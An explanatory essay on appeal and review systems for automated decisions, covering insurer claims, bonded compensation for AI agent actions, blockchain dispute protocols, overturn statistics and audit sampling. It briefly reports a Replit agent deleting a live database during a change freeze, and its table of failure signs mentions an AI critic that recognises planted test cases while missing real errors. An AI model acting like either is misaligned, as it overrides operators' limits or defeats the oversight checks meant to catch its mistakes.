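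Suppose an insurer is paying $100 a night for a family's hotel room, and its AI system decides that their house is fit to live in again. If the system is wrong, moving back into a damp house does the family $300 of harm a day, while if it is right, each extra night in the hotel wastes $100. The insurer should keep paying during an appeal if the chance of an error exceeds 25%.

Suspension also attracts weak appeals. If a ruling takes 40 days, a family with no case gains $4,000 worth of hotel nights just by filing. Ruling within five days reduces that to $500 without deterring anyone who has a good case.

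The insurer could instead stop paying but put $100 a night into a separate account for the family to collect if it wins. This protects the family if the insurer goes bankrupt or refuses to pay, but it doesn't help a family that can't afford the hotel in the meantime. Setting money aside works best when the harmed party can wait for it and both sides can measure the loss.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that change databases, software and cloud services. It sorts their actions into three classes. The agent's own software can undo reversible actions. Compensable actions may leave some damage, but the parties can measure and limit it in advance. Excluded actions, such as leaking private data or making an irreversible payment, can cause harm that no one can repair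 or cap, so they need approval beforehand.

Their system, Recourse, handles a compensable action in five steps:

1. The operator registers what the agent may change, how to repair a mistake, which losses are covered and how to calculate the payout. It also posts a bond.
2. The agent acts without waiting for anyone's approval.
3. The system saves a signed record of what changed.
4. If something goes wrong, the system first tries to repair it, for example by restoring a backup, and records what it couldn't repair.
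5. The customer claims for the remaining loss. The claim succeeds unless someone challenges it in time, and an arbitrator handles cases where the records don't settle the amount.

The challenge window applies to the claim for compensation, so the agent can keep working while the window is open. Before each new action, the system checks that the bond covers all open exposure plus the largest possible payout for that action. In one sample contract, the bond is $10,000 and a database update can lead to a payout of at most $1,000.

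In a simulation, an agent with only permission checks and automatic repair left 5,000 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 2,470 under Recourse. Bond payments accounted for 1,198 units of the difference, and blocking risky actions accounted for the other 1,332. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rules did just as well, so the blockchain is useful mainly when the parties can't agree on someone to hold the money.

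The system also depends on someone checking the claims, but Recourse doesn't pay anyone to do it. This is the verifier's dilemma again. When claimants exaggerated their losses and nobody challenged them, the simulated loss rose from 3,782 units to 18,853.

### Actions that can't wait for an appeal

Some actions are compensable only if the operator has prepared for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a ban on changes. Such a deletion is compensable if a recent backup exists and the parties have agreed how to value the missing data. Without a backup, it is an excluded action.

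Speed can make even reversible actions hard to appeal. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 43,000 actions in a five-day window. If it enters a wrong price and then sends 5,000 invoices, correcting the price doesn't recall the invoices. The operator could let the agent prepare the invoices but require a check before it sends them. Generally, the check should come before the first step that other people will rely on.

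Fast agents can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. In the Recourse simulation, a bond ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. To keep the possible loss within the bond, the agent should take no more than

bond / (maximum loss per action × time needed to detect a fault)

actions per unit of time. If the bond is $10,000, each action can lose at most $1,000, and monitoring detects faults within ten minutes, the limit is one action a minute. Faster detection raises the limit without a larger bond.

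### How flooding works

Flooding is an attempt to win by using up the other side's time or money. On a rollup, an attacker could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker uses many accounts to post 100 different false results, each with a bond.
2. The blockchain can't tell which of the 101 results is correct, so the honest participant has to help defeat all the false ones.
3. If the disputes take place one after another and each lasts a week, the last one ends almost two years later.
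4. If they all take place at once, the honest participant needs enough bonds, fees and computing power for 100 disputes. If the money runs out, a false result can win.

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) points out that limiting the number of participants avoids both problems but could exclude honest people. Newer systems therefore make everyone commit to the whole calculation instead of only its final result. This stops an attacker from posting the correct result and then losing on purpose by defending it badly. It also lets any honest participant take over the defence of the correct result from another without having to trust them.

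*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a way to pay for many disputes with little money. The honest side starts with a few disputes and uses the winnings to fund about twice as many in the next round. If it started with one dispute, it could take on 1,023 opponents in ten rounds.

### BoLD and Dave

BoLD, the system that Arbitrum One has used since February 2025, keeps delays short by running all disputes at once. Anyone who posts a result must put up a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $9 million at the price Arbitrum used. A dispute can require two further bonds, of 555 and 79 ether, as the two sides narrow their disagreement. Arbitrum says the first bond has to be high because a single false result delays everyone's withdrawals. Honest participants get their bonds back.

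With these bonds, an attacker must spend about $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need, so defending against a $1 billion attack takes roughly $155 million. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives $100 million, using an earlier ratio of 10 to 1. People who agree on the correct result can pool their money, so no single defender needs the whole amount. Successful defenders share only 1% of the attacker's lost bonds, to discourage attackers from challenging themselves.

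A dispute that starts at the last moment can delay a result by up to 14 days in total, and submitting more false results doesn't extend that limit. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* gives a slightly different limit: two windows of about 6.4 days each, plus two days in which a security council can intervene.

Dave, a system designed by Nehab and colleagues, makes false results compete against each other. It divides results into groups of up to four and matches every result in a group against every other. Each result that doesn't win its group receives a mark. Results with similar numbers of marks then meet in the next round, and a result is eliminated after 21 marks.

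The 21 marks protect honest participants whose messages an attacker is blocking. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker can block messages for no more than a week in total. An attacker needs more than eight hours of blocking to make the correct result lose a round, so making it lose 21 rounds would take more than a week. A result with 21 marks must therefore be false.

Because each round weakens many false results at once, the length of a dispute grows only with the logarithm of the number of false results. Nehab and colleagues estimate that, with no blocking, a dispute lasts at most about 22 days with 16 participants, 33 days with 65,536 and 43 days with 4 billion. They also compare the systems under an attack that costs the attacker 3 million ether. PRT is Dave's predecessor and uses an ordinary knockout tournament.

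| System | Defender's bond | Defender's other spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD, with its current three levels | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |
| PRT, simplified version | 1 ether | 1 ether | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |

The defender must have these amounts available up front but recovers them after winning. A single person could defend Dave against an attacker with almost any amount of money, while BoLD's defenders would need to raise over $1 billion. In return, BoLD limits the delay much more tightly, which matters when billions of dollars are waiting. This comparison comes from Dave's designers, whose figures for Dave are based on theory and simulation. PRT has had some exposure to real attackers, since it has protected a rollup from November 2025 whose funds anyone can take by breaking it, according to L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2*.

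### When appeals outrun human reviewers

The insurer's adjusters face a harder version of this problem. A language model can write an appeal for a few cents, but reviewing it costs about $200, so the insurer spends thousands of times as much as an attacker. To match BoLD's ratio of 6.46 to 1, each appellant who fails would have to forfeit about $1,290, more than half of a $2,400 claim. Dave's method doesn't help much either, because one homeowner's appeal seldom contradicts another's, so the two usually can't eliminate each other.

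Courts and public bodies are already reporting heavier workloads. In Britain, claims against employers rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*). The backlog had reached about 70,000 by the end of June 2026. Judges describe AI's contribution as anecdotal, so other causes may explain much of the increase (EconoTimes, *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings*, 2026). In October, Canadian appeal judge Susan Griffin said that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026).

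Suppose an adjuster can decide 50 appeals a week. Homeowners usually file 40, of which 12 should succeed. A new website then starts writing free appeals from a template and adds 60 a week, of which only three should succeed. The backlog grows by 50 appeals a week, so after ten weeks a new appellant must wait ten weeks for a ruling. Delays would grow even if the number of appeals stayed just below what the adjuster can handle. In a simple queueing model where appeals arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from filing to ruling is half a working day at 40 appeals a week and a full week at 49.

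The table compares possible responses. It assumes that the adjuster always rules correctly, that a quarter of the original 40 homeowners can't spare $200, that the 60 template appeals all make the same losing argument, and that a model ranking the appeals puts 13 of the 15 good ones in its top 50.

| Response | Appeals reviewed each week | Wrong denials corrected | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
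| Hear appeals in order | 50 | 7.5 | Nobody formally, but the wait keeps growing |
| Require a $200 bond | 30 | 9 | People without $200, and people whose good case looks weak |
| Merge the template appeals | 41 | 12 | People whose facts differ from the template |
| Put likely winners first | 50 | 13 | People with unusual cases |
| Accept the first 50 filed | 50 | 2.5, if the website files first | People who write their own appeals |
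| Choose 50 by lot | 50 | 7.5 | Half of all appellants |

The bond deters weak appeals because an appellant with a 5% chance of winning $2,400 won't risk $200, but it also excludes six people with good cases. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports calls for British judges to deter weak AI-written cases by ordering litigants to pay costs. Such orders also make losing expensive, but a judge can consider how unreasonable the case was before setting the amount. An insurer could instead require bonds only from professional challengers, as suggested earlier, and treat companies that file in bulk as professionals.

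Merging the appeals gives the best result for the least work here. The adjuster decides the template's argument once and applies the ruling to all 60 appeals. To protect the three people with good cases, the insurer should ask everyone in the group whether any fact in their own case would change the outcome, and separately review the appeals of those who provide evidence of such a fact. A mistake in the shared ruling would affect the whole group, so the adjuster should decide it as carefully as a precedent.

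Putting likely winners first doesn't reduce the number of appeals, so low-ranked ones may never get a hearing. The insurer could reserve 10 of its 50 weekly hearings for the appeals that have waited longest. It could also put urgent cases first, such as those of families who can't live in their homes, but then everyone would have a reason to call their case urgent.

A limit of one open appeal per person would not help in this example, because each appeal comes from a different homeowner. It would help against one person who files hundreds, unless that person can file under other names. A weekly limit on all appeals favours whoever files fastest, which will usually be software. Drawing lots is fairer but still rejects half of the good cases.

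The insurer could also hire more adjusters, but reviewing the 60 template appeals individually would cost $12,000 a week to correct denials worth $7,200. Starting with the $5 model review from the earlier example would cost $300 for all of them. Unlike adjusters' time, model review can expand as quickly as the number of AI-written appeals.

Any deadline for reviewers also needs a consequence. The insurer should pay a daily late fee on each overdue appeal that eventually succeeds. It would then have a reason to hire enough reviewers, and people with weak cases would gain nothing from the delay. If overdue appeals failed automatically instead, the insurer would save money by employing too few reviewers. If they succeeded automatically, people could profit by flooding the insurer with weak appeals, and 50 unanswered appeals a week would cost it $120,000.

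## Judging from its figures whether a ladder works

An insurer that answers every appeal on time may still have a ladder that misses most errors. Suppose two insurers have reviewers who never make mistakes, and each insurer issues 10,000 denials, receives 160 challenges and reverses 80 of the denials.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 160 | 160 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 50% |
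| Wrong denials | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of wrong denials that homeowners challenged | 80% | 4% |
| Wrong denials among the 9,840 unchallenged | 20 (0.2%) | 1,920 (19.5%) |

The first insurer explains its denials and makes appealing easy. The second gives no reasons, so its customers seldom know enough to object. The first two rows alone don't distinguish the insurers. But if each insurer audited 300 randomly chosen unchallenged denials, the first would probably find one error or none, and the second would find about 59.

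A high overturn rate is just as ambiguous. The decision maker may be making poor decisions, or people may be challenging only when they are almost sure to win. Making decisions harder to challenge can therefore raise the overturn rate without changing any first decisions, as happened with the form that Atreja and colleagues tested on Reddit.

### Which disputes reach a reviewer

George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). A trial costs both sides money, so a plaintiff and a defendant who expect the same result are better off settling. They go to trial mainly when they disagree about who would win, and they disagree most often about cases close to the line between winning and losing.

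Suppose a court scores the evidence for each claim from 0 to 100 and finds for the plaintiff if the score is above 50. Each side can predict the score to within 10 points. Both know how a case with a score of 20 or 80 would end, so they settle it. The cases that go to trial score between 40 and 60, and plaintiffs win about half of them. If the court lowers the line to 30, it favours many more claims, but the cases that go to trial now score between 20 and 40, and plaintiffs still win about half.

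The 50% result requires both sides to have similar stakes, predict the outcome equally well, and be able to settle. In an AI ladder, a homeowner often decides alone whether to appeal, and the insurer may care more about the precedent than about the $2,400. Overturn rates can then stay far from 50%, but they still describe only the cases that people chose to dispute.

A reviewer that picks its own cases adds another layer of selection. Yoshino, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, says that many of the board's binding decisions corrected obvious mistakes (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). The board's overturn rate therefore does not indicate how often Meta is wrong.

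### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's own health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all of their members need advance approval for some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives these figures, which insurers reported to the government:

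| Stage | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials appealed | About 470,000 (11.5%) |
| Appeals that succeeded in full or in part | About 380,000 (80.7%) |

These figures mean that insurers reversed about 9% of their denials, at least in part, not that 80.7% of all denials were wrong. The share of wrong denials would be about 9% if all the unappealed denials were correct, and about 98% if they were all wrong. It could even be below 9% because, as KFF points out, some first requests may have lacked the necessary documents.

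Comparing insurers doesn't help much. Patients or their doctors appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but 1.6% of those by Kaiser. Appeals succeeded 95.5% of the time at Centene and 51.0% at Kaiser. The figures don't separate kinds of treatment, so an insurer could have a high overturn rate because it denies care carelessly or because it handles more requests with missing paperwork.

The government's own Medicare programme requires advance approval for far fewer services. Its figures for 2022 show how misleading an overturn rate can be:

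| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |

Medical equipment has the highest overturn rate but the smallest share of denials reversed. Neither column shows which service had the most wrong denials.

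The same problem affects a lawsuit that patients' families brought against UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint puts the model's error rate at 90%, because more than 90% of appealed coverage denials were reversed. But it also says only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals account for about two denials in every thousand, and the model's error rate on the rest could be almost anything. UnitedHealth says the model doesn't make coverage decisions. The national Medicare Advantage figures don't separate algorithmic decisions from human ones, so they can't settle the dispute.

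### Platform moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms a free internal appeal against moderation decisions. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, whose rulings don't bind the platform. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions internally and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

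Platforms first had to use a standard report format for the second half of 2025. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on those reports, counts 45.3 million internal complaints with a known outcome, of which 39.1% succeeded at least in part. The next table combines Maynard's figures for two platforms with data from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Precision is the platform's own estimate of the share of a system's removals that were right.

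| Second half of 2025 | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation actions on the platform's own initiative | 258.7 million | 78.2 million, including ads |
| Internal complaints | 15.4 million | 7.0 million |
| Complaints per 100 actions | 6 | 9 |
| Complaints that succeeded | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| Precision of automated moderation | 97.6% | 86.4%, excluding ads |

TikTok's overturn rate is almost five times YouTube's. Yet by the platforms' own estimates, about 14% of YouTube's automated removals of user content are wrong, compared with 2.4% of TikTok's. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, over 90% of the total for all very large platforms. Its overturn rate could be low because many complaints are weak, because reviewers uphold too many decisions, or because users with good cases don't complain for fear of suspension.

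Even the share of decisions appealed is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported 258.7 million actions in its own report, but the EU's public database contained only 169.2 million. Complaints equalled 6% of the larger figure and 9% of the smaller one. Neither percentage is exact, because complaints can concern decisions from an earlier period or posts that a platform left up after someone reported them.

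Accuracy figures can mislead too. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, though its automated systems caught only 52% of violations. Both figures can be correct, because nearly all posts are harmless and the accuracy is rounded. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) put the company's accuracy at 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but the company's standardised report for the second half gave 91.8%. A change in the calculation seems a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in moderation.

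In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. When people review so few of the first decisions, the quality of the appeal process matters more. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain their case or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, Meta may have rejected some valid complaints.

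### When a platform doesn't send the file

Very few disputes go beyond the platform's internal complaint process. Kieran Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to settlement bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe could rule for the user by default when a platform didn't supply the disputed content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Many rulings for users follow from missing evidence rather than from a judgment that the platform was wrong.

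| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 |

The overturn rate is 88% with the defaults counted and 59% without them. The 59% also depends on the mix of disputes, because the centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove it, and 35% of account suspensions. The 35% may not be typical, since the centre had received the content for fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes.

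User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified overall but 72.1% when it carried out a substantive legal review. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and so have an interest in showing that the system is useful. The paper also reports that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok but around 13% at Meta's platforms. A designer should therefore count a correction only when the operator has carried it out.

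### What successful appeals can prove

Reversals can't measure an error rate, but they can set a minimum for it. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, use this to test whether a platform has kept a promise about its errors. The platform has broken its promise if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b,

where D is the number of decisions, R is the number reversed on appeal, and b is the highest error rate the platform promised. The term ε is the largest plausible share of reversals that don't reflect a real error, such as those made out of goodwill. The test works whoever appeals, because errors that nobody challenged could only add to the total.

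Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers had promised that at most 5% of their denials would be wrong. They reversed 9.3% of denials, so they would have broken that promise unless more than 46% of the reversals happened for reasons other than a wrong denial. If they had promised at most 12%, the test couldn't have shown a broken promise, because patients appealed only 11.5% of denials. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta and present only theory, would report such a result as "uninformative", not as a pass.

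The test works only if the operator makes its promise in advance, every reversal concerns one of the D decisions, and reviewers use the same evidence and the same standard as the first decision maker. The adjuster who phones the plumber doesn't meet the last condition, because the call adds new evidence and the AI system may have judged the original file correctly.

Such cases may be common. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied appeals by Amazon sellers and explain that second reviewers often reverse a rejection because they made extra checks, such as confirming that an invoice was genuine. A language model given only the file matched those reviewers' decisions 70.8% of the time. This rose to 87.5% when the model had to reason from specific checks and could request missing information. An operator should therefore record whether each reversal came from a different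 judgment, which calls for a better model, or from new evidence, which calls for better evidence collection.

The DSA requires platforms to report their accuracy, but it does not define accuracy or require them to promise a level in advance. A platform could measure accuracy as the share of decisions not reversed on appeal, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

Reversals can also reveal a fault in an audit. TikTok's successful complaints equal about 2.8% of its own-initiative actions, slightly more than the 2.4% of automated removals that TikTok estimates were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues advise first checking whether two such counts cover the same decisions, and these probably don't. If they did, the conflict would be evidence of faulty measurement rather than poor moderation, because a sound audit would find more errors if moderation got worse, and reversals would stay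 below its estimate.

### The measures a designer needs

In the earlier example, 500 of an insurer's 10,000 denials were wrong. Homeowners brought 200 challenges, 150 of them against wrong denials, and the ladder reversed 120 denials. The insurer's records contain only the total numbers of denials, challenges and reversals, so it has to estimate how many denials were wrong and how many of those were challenged.

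| Measure | How to obtain it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among unchallenged decisions | Random audit of those decisions | 350 / 9,800 = 3.6% |
| Share of errors challenged | The same audit, plus a careful second review of a sample of challenged decisions | 150 / 500 = 30% |
| Share of challenges that are sound | Second review of the challenged decisions | 150 / 200 = 75% |
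| Accuracy at each level | Cases with known answers, or second review of a sample of rulings | 120 / 150 = 80% of wrong denials reversed |
| Time to final ruling | Records of closed and open cases | Not given |

The overturn rate here is 60%, even though 75% of the challenges were sound, because the reviewers wrongly upheld 30 denials. The insurer should also measure how often reviewers reverse correct denials.

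Averages over closed cases can make a slow ladder look fast. If the insurer closes 50 easy appeals in five days each and leaves 50 difficult ones open for two months, its average for closed cases is five days. The insurer should report how long the slowest tenth of appeals take and how old the open ones are, counting from the date of the first decision.

The insurer needs to calculate all these measures separately for each group of people it affects, such as speakers of different languages. Two groups may receive the same number of wrong denials, but one may challenge 50% of them and the other only 5%. The ladder then protects the first group far better, even though the AI system treats both alike.

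### How many decisions to audit

Random audits can deter errors, but here they are used to measure them. Their precision depends mainly on the number of files audited, not on the total number of decisions. Suppose 1% of unchallenged decisions are wrong and the audit finds exactly that share.

| Decisions audited | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–5.4% |
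| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.8% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.7–1.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |

Auditing 1,000 files at the adjuster's $200 each would cost $200,000 and still leave the error rate uncertain by a factor of more than three. The insurer would need about 2,300 audits before a change and another 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. Even if 300 audits found no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%.

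Small groups need their own samples. If a group makes up 5% of customers, a random sample of 1,000 files will include only about 50 of theirs. Even if 5% of the group's denials were wrong, there would be an 8% chance of finding none of the errors. The insurer can audit more of the group's files, then give each of those files less weight when it calculates the overall rate. It can also audit more of the decisions the model made with low confidence, as long as every decision, including high-confidence ones, has a known chance of selection.

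Auditors make mistakes as well. If e is the true error rate, s the share of errors that auditors catch and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly flag, they will report an error rate of

e × s + (1 − e) × f.

If the true error rate is 1%, auditors who catch 90% of errors (s) and wrongly flag 2% of correct decisions (f) will report a rate of 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the errors they report will be false alarms. The insurer can have a second auditor check the 29 flagged files in each 1,000. If it knows s and f from test cases, it can also recover the true rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by s − f.

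### Signs of particular failures

Each of the following signs combines at least two measures, because a change in one alone usually has several explanations.

| Sign | Likely failure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges fall while audited errors hold steady | Something is discouraging challengers | Bonds, deadlines, denial letters and unfinished appeal forms |
| Audited errors rise while reversals hold steady | Errors are moving to places where nobody challenges | Which groups and kinds of claim the new errors affect |
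| The overturn rate falls, and reviewers correct fewer known errors | Reviewers are deferring to lower rulings | Whether they decide before seeing those rulings |
| An AI critic finds planted errors but misses those that audits find | The critic recognises the tests | How planted files differ from ordinary ones |
| Reviewers keep reversing the same kind of decision | Rulings aren't reaching the AI system | Training data and the model's instructions |
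| Reversals fall while settlements rise | The operator is paying to keep errors off the record | The claims it settled |
| One group has as many audited errors as others but fewer challenges | That group has poorer access to appeals | Language, cost and availability of help |
| Closed appeals are quick, but open ones keep getting older | Reviewers are leaving difficult cases until last | The order in which they take cases |

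These signs narrow down the possible causes but don't prove one. If challenges fall after the insurer introduces a $50 bond, it can test whether the bond is responsible by waiving it for a random half of new denials. Suppose 10,000 homeowners without the bond win 200 challenges, while 10,000 with it win 120. The two groups should have had about the same number of wrong denials, so the bond is probably preventing about 80 corrections.

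## A complete design worked through with numbers

Suppose a large insurer uses an AI system to decide 100,000 small claims a month, such as claims for broken phones and lost luggage. Claimants can challenge denials, and the insurer's AI critic can challenge payments that look too high. The first challenge is free and goes to a stronger model. The losing side can then appeal to a human adjuster, whose ruling is final. Every input in this table is an assumption.

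| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 100,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 3% |
| Value of correcting a wrong decision | $400 |
| Model review | $2, right 90% of the time |
| Human review | $60, right 95% of the time |
| Wrong decisions that someone challenges | 70% |
| Right decisions that someone challenges | 2% |
| Model's wrong rulings that the loser appeals | 80% |
| Model's correct rulings that the loser appeals | 5% |

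Both reviewers are assumed to be as accurate on wrong decisions as on right ones.

### Following the cases

The AI system makes 3,000 wrong decisions and 97,000 right ones. Challengers dispute 70% of the wrong ones (2,100) and 2% of the right ones (1,940), so 4,040 cases reach the model. It rules correctly on 3,636 of them and wrongly on 404. The losers appeal 323 of the wrong rulings and 182 of the correct ones, which sends 505 cases to the adjusters.

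| | Decisions that began wrong | Decisions that began right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Challenged | 2,100 | 1,940 | 4,040 |
| Model rules wrongly | 210 | 194 | 404 |
| Model's wrong rulings appealed | 168 | 155 | 323 |
| Model's correct rulings appealed | 95 | 87 | 182 |
| Adjuster rules wrongly | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Wrong at the end | 955 | 51 | 1,006 |

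The 1,006 remaining errors consist of 900 that nobody challenged, 81 wrong rulings by the model that nobody appealed, and 25 mistakes by adjusters. Of the 1,006, 51 were correct decisions until a reviewer changed them.

The model reviews cost $8,080 and the human reviews cost $30,300, for a total of about $38,400. The ladder removes 1,994 errors, worth about $798,000, at roughly $19 each. The model removes 1,696 of these for less than $5 each, and the adjusters remove the other 298 for about $102 each. These figures leave out the challengers' time and the cost of running the critic.

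### The bond for a human review

A $60 review that can produce a $400 correction is worth holding when the chance of success is above 60 / 400, or 15%. If an appeal costs the appellant $5 in time, the earlier formula for matching the appellant's break-even probability to this threshold gives a bond of

(0.15 × 400 − 5) / (1 − 0.15) = about $65.

Without a bond, people with bad cases would profit from appealing. Adjusters wrongly reverse 5% of correct rulings, so a hopeless appeal wins $20 on average and costs $5. If everyone who received a correct ruling noticed this and appealed, the adjusters would have 3,959 cases instead of 505, and the remaining errors would rise to 1,179. With a $65 bond, a hopeless appeal loses about $47 on average, while someone with a good case still gains about $372. Any bond above $16 would deter people who know they have a bad case. The 5% who appeal correct rulings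 in the example misjudge their chances.

The 15% threshold counts every successful appeal as a correction, but some succeed only because the adjuster makes a mistake. Allowing for those mistakes, a review is worth $60 only if the model's ruling has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. The appellant then has a 23% chance of winning, which raises the bond to about $113. The lower bond, based on the 15% threshold, is a better starting point for individuals because they are often cautious. Where European law guarantees human intervention, the bond should be zero.

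### Other ways to spend the money

The AI system in this example is right 97% of the time, which makes it more accurate than either reviewer. The ladder still helps because challengers pick out the doubtful decisions. If a share w of the cases sent to a reviewer is wrong, and the reviewer is right with probability r, each review removes on average

w − (1 − r)

errors. Challenges raise w from 3% to 52%, so each model review removes 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42 errors. Among the rulings that reach an adjuster, 64% are wrong, and each human review removes 0.59 errors. For a randomly chosen decision, the result is negative for both reviewers.

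| Arrangement | Review cost a month | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 3,000 |
| The ladder | $38,400 | 1,006 |
| Challenges go to the model, with no appeal | $8,100 | 1,304 |
| Challenges go straight to an adjuster | $242,400 | 1,102 |
| The ladder, with every decision the model upholds also going to an adjuster | $140,400 | 1,049 |
| Adjusters review 505 random decisions | $30,300 | 3,010 |
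| The model reviews every decision | $200,000 | 10,000 |
| The model reviews every decision, and an adjuster checks each reversal it proposes | $944,000 | 920 |

Reviewing 505 decisions at random would fix about 14 errors and reverse about 24 correct decisions. An insurer that audits at random to measure errors should therefore have a second person confirm each apparent error before changing the decision. Having the model review every decision would fix 2,700 errors and reverse 9,700 correct decisions.

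Sending all challenges straight to adjusters costs six times as much as the ladder and leaves more errors. In the ladder, adjusters see mostly cases that the model got wrong, so their own mistakes affect fewer correct rulings.

Automatic escalation fails here for a similar reason, though Medicare Advantage already uses it. When a plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Government inspectors have suggested that this may lead plans to take more care over the first appeal, a benefit the table leaves out. Automatic escalation also protects people who would have given up. If losers appealed only 40% of the model's wrong rulings, automatic escalation would leave fewer errors than the ordinary ladder.

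### What reviews cost in late 2026

A thorough review by one of the best models costs $2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so reading a long file of 150,000 tokens would cost $1.20 and writing 20,000 tokens of analysis would cost $0.80. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter of those prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. It also lists a 40% discount on eligible work that can wait up to eight hours, as most appeals can.

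A review by a team of models costs more. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents look for different kinds of fault in a code change and another step checks their findings, at an average cost of $15–25 a review. The insurer could afford that, since the model level would pay for itself at any price below $168 a review (0.42 × $400).

The price of human review varies much more. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI systems, advertises average pay of $86 an hour. At that rate, $60 buys 42 minutes. Simple checks can take far less time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates reviews of applications for SNAP, the main food aid programme in the United States. It assumes that checking one problem flagged by an AI system takes five minutes at $40 an hour, so each check costs $3.33.

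Independent review by outside specialists costs far more than $60:

- A medical review in California costs $726 with one reviewer, or $2,607 with three for an experimental treatment, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (2025).
- Arbitrators who settle payment disputes between American health insurers and medical providers charge $425–800 for a single case in 2026, according to CMS's *List of certified independent dispute resolution entities*, published by the agency that runs Medicare.

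In this example, a human review pays for itself on average if it costs no more than 0.59 × $400, or $236. The insurer can afford its own adjusters at that price, but it can afford an outside arbitrator only for larger claims or for cases whose rulings will settle many others.

### How accurate reviewers are

The 95% accuracy assumed for adjusters looks reasonable. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested people and language models on car, property and health insurance claims. Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the cases and correctly decided whether to pay in 96.8% of them. They worked from complete files, so an adjuster with 42 minutes and missing documents might do worse.

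The 90% assumed for the model looks optimistic for whole claims. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the right decision in 74–80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48–73%. Stronger models have appeared since, and the ladder's reviewer would have a written objection to guide it. But the claim files were synthetic, and real ones can contain missing or conflicting evidence. In 48–67% of cases, the models reached the right decision but misjudged at least one of the rules that applied. An operator that trains its AI system on the reviewer's reasons as well as its verdicts could therefore teach the system mistakes.

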